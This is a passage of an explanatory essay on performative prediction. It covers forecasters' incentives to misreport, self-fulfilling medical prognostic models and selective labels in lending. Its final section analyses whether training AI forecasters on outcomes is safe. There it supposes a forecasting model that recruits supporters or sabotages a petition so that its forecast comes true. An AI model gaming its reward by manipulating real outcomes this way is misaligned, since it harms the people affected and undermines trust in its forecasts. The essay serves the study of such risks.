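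A developer could avoid the problem by withholding a random share of forecasts and training only on those. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits to the usual model of forecasting and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourage manipulation.

Forecasters can also give a separate probability for each possible action, but this can give them an incentive to misreport. Suppose policy A has a 50% chance of success and policy B has a 10% chance. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the government chooses A and the forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives A only 5%, the government chooses B and the forecaster expects 0.09, which is better because lower scores are better. Nobody learns that the forecast for A was wrong, because A is never tried. Oesterheld and colleagues cite a proposal by Chen and others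 to fix this by sometimes choosing the action at random, so that any forecast might be tested.

### When an accurate model harms patients

In medicine, forecasts are often made to change the outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to reduce its use of radiotherapy in patients with end-stage disease. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who would benefit.

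Suppose equal numbers of patients have slow-growing and fast-growing tumours. When everyone receives treatment, the model correctly forecasts 60% survival for the slow-growing group and 40% for the fast-growing group. Without treatment, only 20% of the fast-growing group survive.

| | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Overall survival | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
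| Before the model | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| After the model | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 | 0.22 |

One patient in ten dies who would otherwise have lived, yet the model ranks patients better than before and its Brier score improves. A calibration check detects a change, because the 40% forecasts now come true only 20% of the time. But if a developer responds by retraining the model, it will forecast 20% instead, which restores calibration and leaves the harmful policy in place.

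Good calibration both before and after a model's introduction isn't reassuring either, because a useful model should make some of its own forecasts wrong by changing outcomes. In the simplified setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, good calibration at both times means that the model either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how a model's predictions can affect the outcomes it is later trained on. A model gives a 9% chance of survival to a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital uses a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body only for patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient goes without it and dies. The next version of the model, trained on such deaths, forecasts a 0%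 chance of survival. The opposite can happen when a model warns of septic shock and doctors prevent it by acting on the warning, because the model then appears to have exaggerated the risk.

Turtel and colleagues trained a student model on hospital notes, and it learned from outcomes under the care that staff chose at the time. It may forecast a low risk because doctors usually intervene, so a low forecast is not a reason for them to withhold care.

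Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps patients by giving it to randomly chosen groups of clinicians and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. Researchers can also train a model to predict what would happen with and without treatment, but this requires trial data or records of everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This helps only if some similar patients still receive treatment.

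### Outcomes that decisions hide

A decision can also prevent anyone from observing the relevant outcome. A lender sees repayment only for the loans it grants, and a court sees whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if a judge releases them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It can occur even when the resolver makes no errors, and waiting will not supply the missing labels as it does for questions that are still open.

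Suppose 1,000 loan applicants look identical in a bank's records, but 500 have a 10% risk of default and the other 500 have a 40% risk. Loan officers can partly tell the two groups apart in interviews.

| | Reliable | Risky | Expected defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 400 | 100 | 80 | 16% |
| Refused | 100 | 400 | 170 if approved | 34% |
| All applicants | 500 | 500 | 250 if approved | 25% |

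A student trained on the approved loans learns to forecast 16% for everyone, less than half the true risk among those refused. As with a resolver's systematic errors, more data of the same kind won't correct this error, and testing on such data won't reveal it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the test measures error only among people approved by earlier decisions. If the bank then replaces its officers with the student and lends to everyone, it will have 250 defaults instead of the 160 it expected.

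Without further assumptions, any number of the 500 refused applicants might have defaulted, so the overall default rate could be anywhere from 8% to 58%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops ways to estimate bounds when judges or applicants act on private information. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives conditions for an exact answer. In the bank's case, the records would have to contain everything relevant that the officers' decisions depended on, and every kind of applicant would need some chance of approval. But De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the records are complete. For example, if officers refuse every applicant of some kind,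 there are no outcomes from that group to reweight.

Random approval solves the problem directly. If the bank lends to a random 50 of the 500 people it would have refused, about 17 will default, which gives an estimate of 34% with a standard error of 7 points. The bank loses money on those defaults. A court would find it much harder to justify releasing people at random.

Differences between decision-makers can provide some of the same information, as *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains. Suppose loan applicants go to officers at random. A strict officer approves 500 of every 1,000, and 80 of them default. A lenient officer approves the same kinds of people plus another 300, and 170 default. The extra 300 must account for the other 90 defaults, a rate of 30%. The comparison gives no information about the 200 whom both officers refuse.

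*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) discusses a milder experiment by Ben-Michael and colleagues, in which people make every decision but see an AI recommendation in only a random half of cases. The two halves contain about the same number of applicants who would default if given a loan, so each extra default among approved loans in one half implies one fewer would-be defaulter among its refusals. Researchers can therefore calculate exactly how much the recommendations change the rate of mistakes. They can only set bounds on how an AI deciding alone would perform, because it might approve people whom every officer refused.

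### Whether rewarding outcomes is safe

Levy argues that training models to forecast is safer than making them increasingly capable agents. A forecaster can read widely, but it only has to output a probability. Its reward depends on what happened, which is simpler and more objective than whether a user liked the answer. Levy thinks a strongly superhuman forecaster could help solve most of humanity's problems while being less likely than an agent to kill people.

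This argument is fairly strong for training on resolved events, where the system cannot raise its reward by influencing the outcome. It is weaker for a system that learns from the effects of its own forecasts. The reward is objective, but an accurate forecast earns the same reward whichever outcome occurs, as the bank example shows. Even a system that can only output probabilities affects the world through the people who read them.

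The incentive becomes much stronger if the system can act in other ways. Suppose a student that can post messages online forecasts whether a petition will reach 10,000 signatures. If the chance is 50%, an honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the student recruits enough people to raise the chance to 95% and forecasts 95%, its expected score improves to 0.0475. It would get the same expected score by sabotaging the petition until the chance falls to 5% and forecasting 5%.

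Levy also suggests rewarding advice by how happy users are with it in retrospect. Advice is meant to change what the user does, so this reward necessarily depends on the system's influence. It could favour advice that makes people better off, but also advice that lowers their expectations.

Training on resolved events doesn't reward a model for influencing outcomes, but it doesn't teach the model to avoid influencing them either. A model that only reports what the evidence supports may give the same forecasts about the past, and earn the same rewards, as one that would shape events if it could. Oesterheld and colleagues caution that a trained model may pursue a different objective in new situations, even if its training set the right incentives. Developers therefore also need to limit what the model can do, and to exclude outcomes that its published forecasts may have influenced when they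 train later versions or choose between versions.
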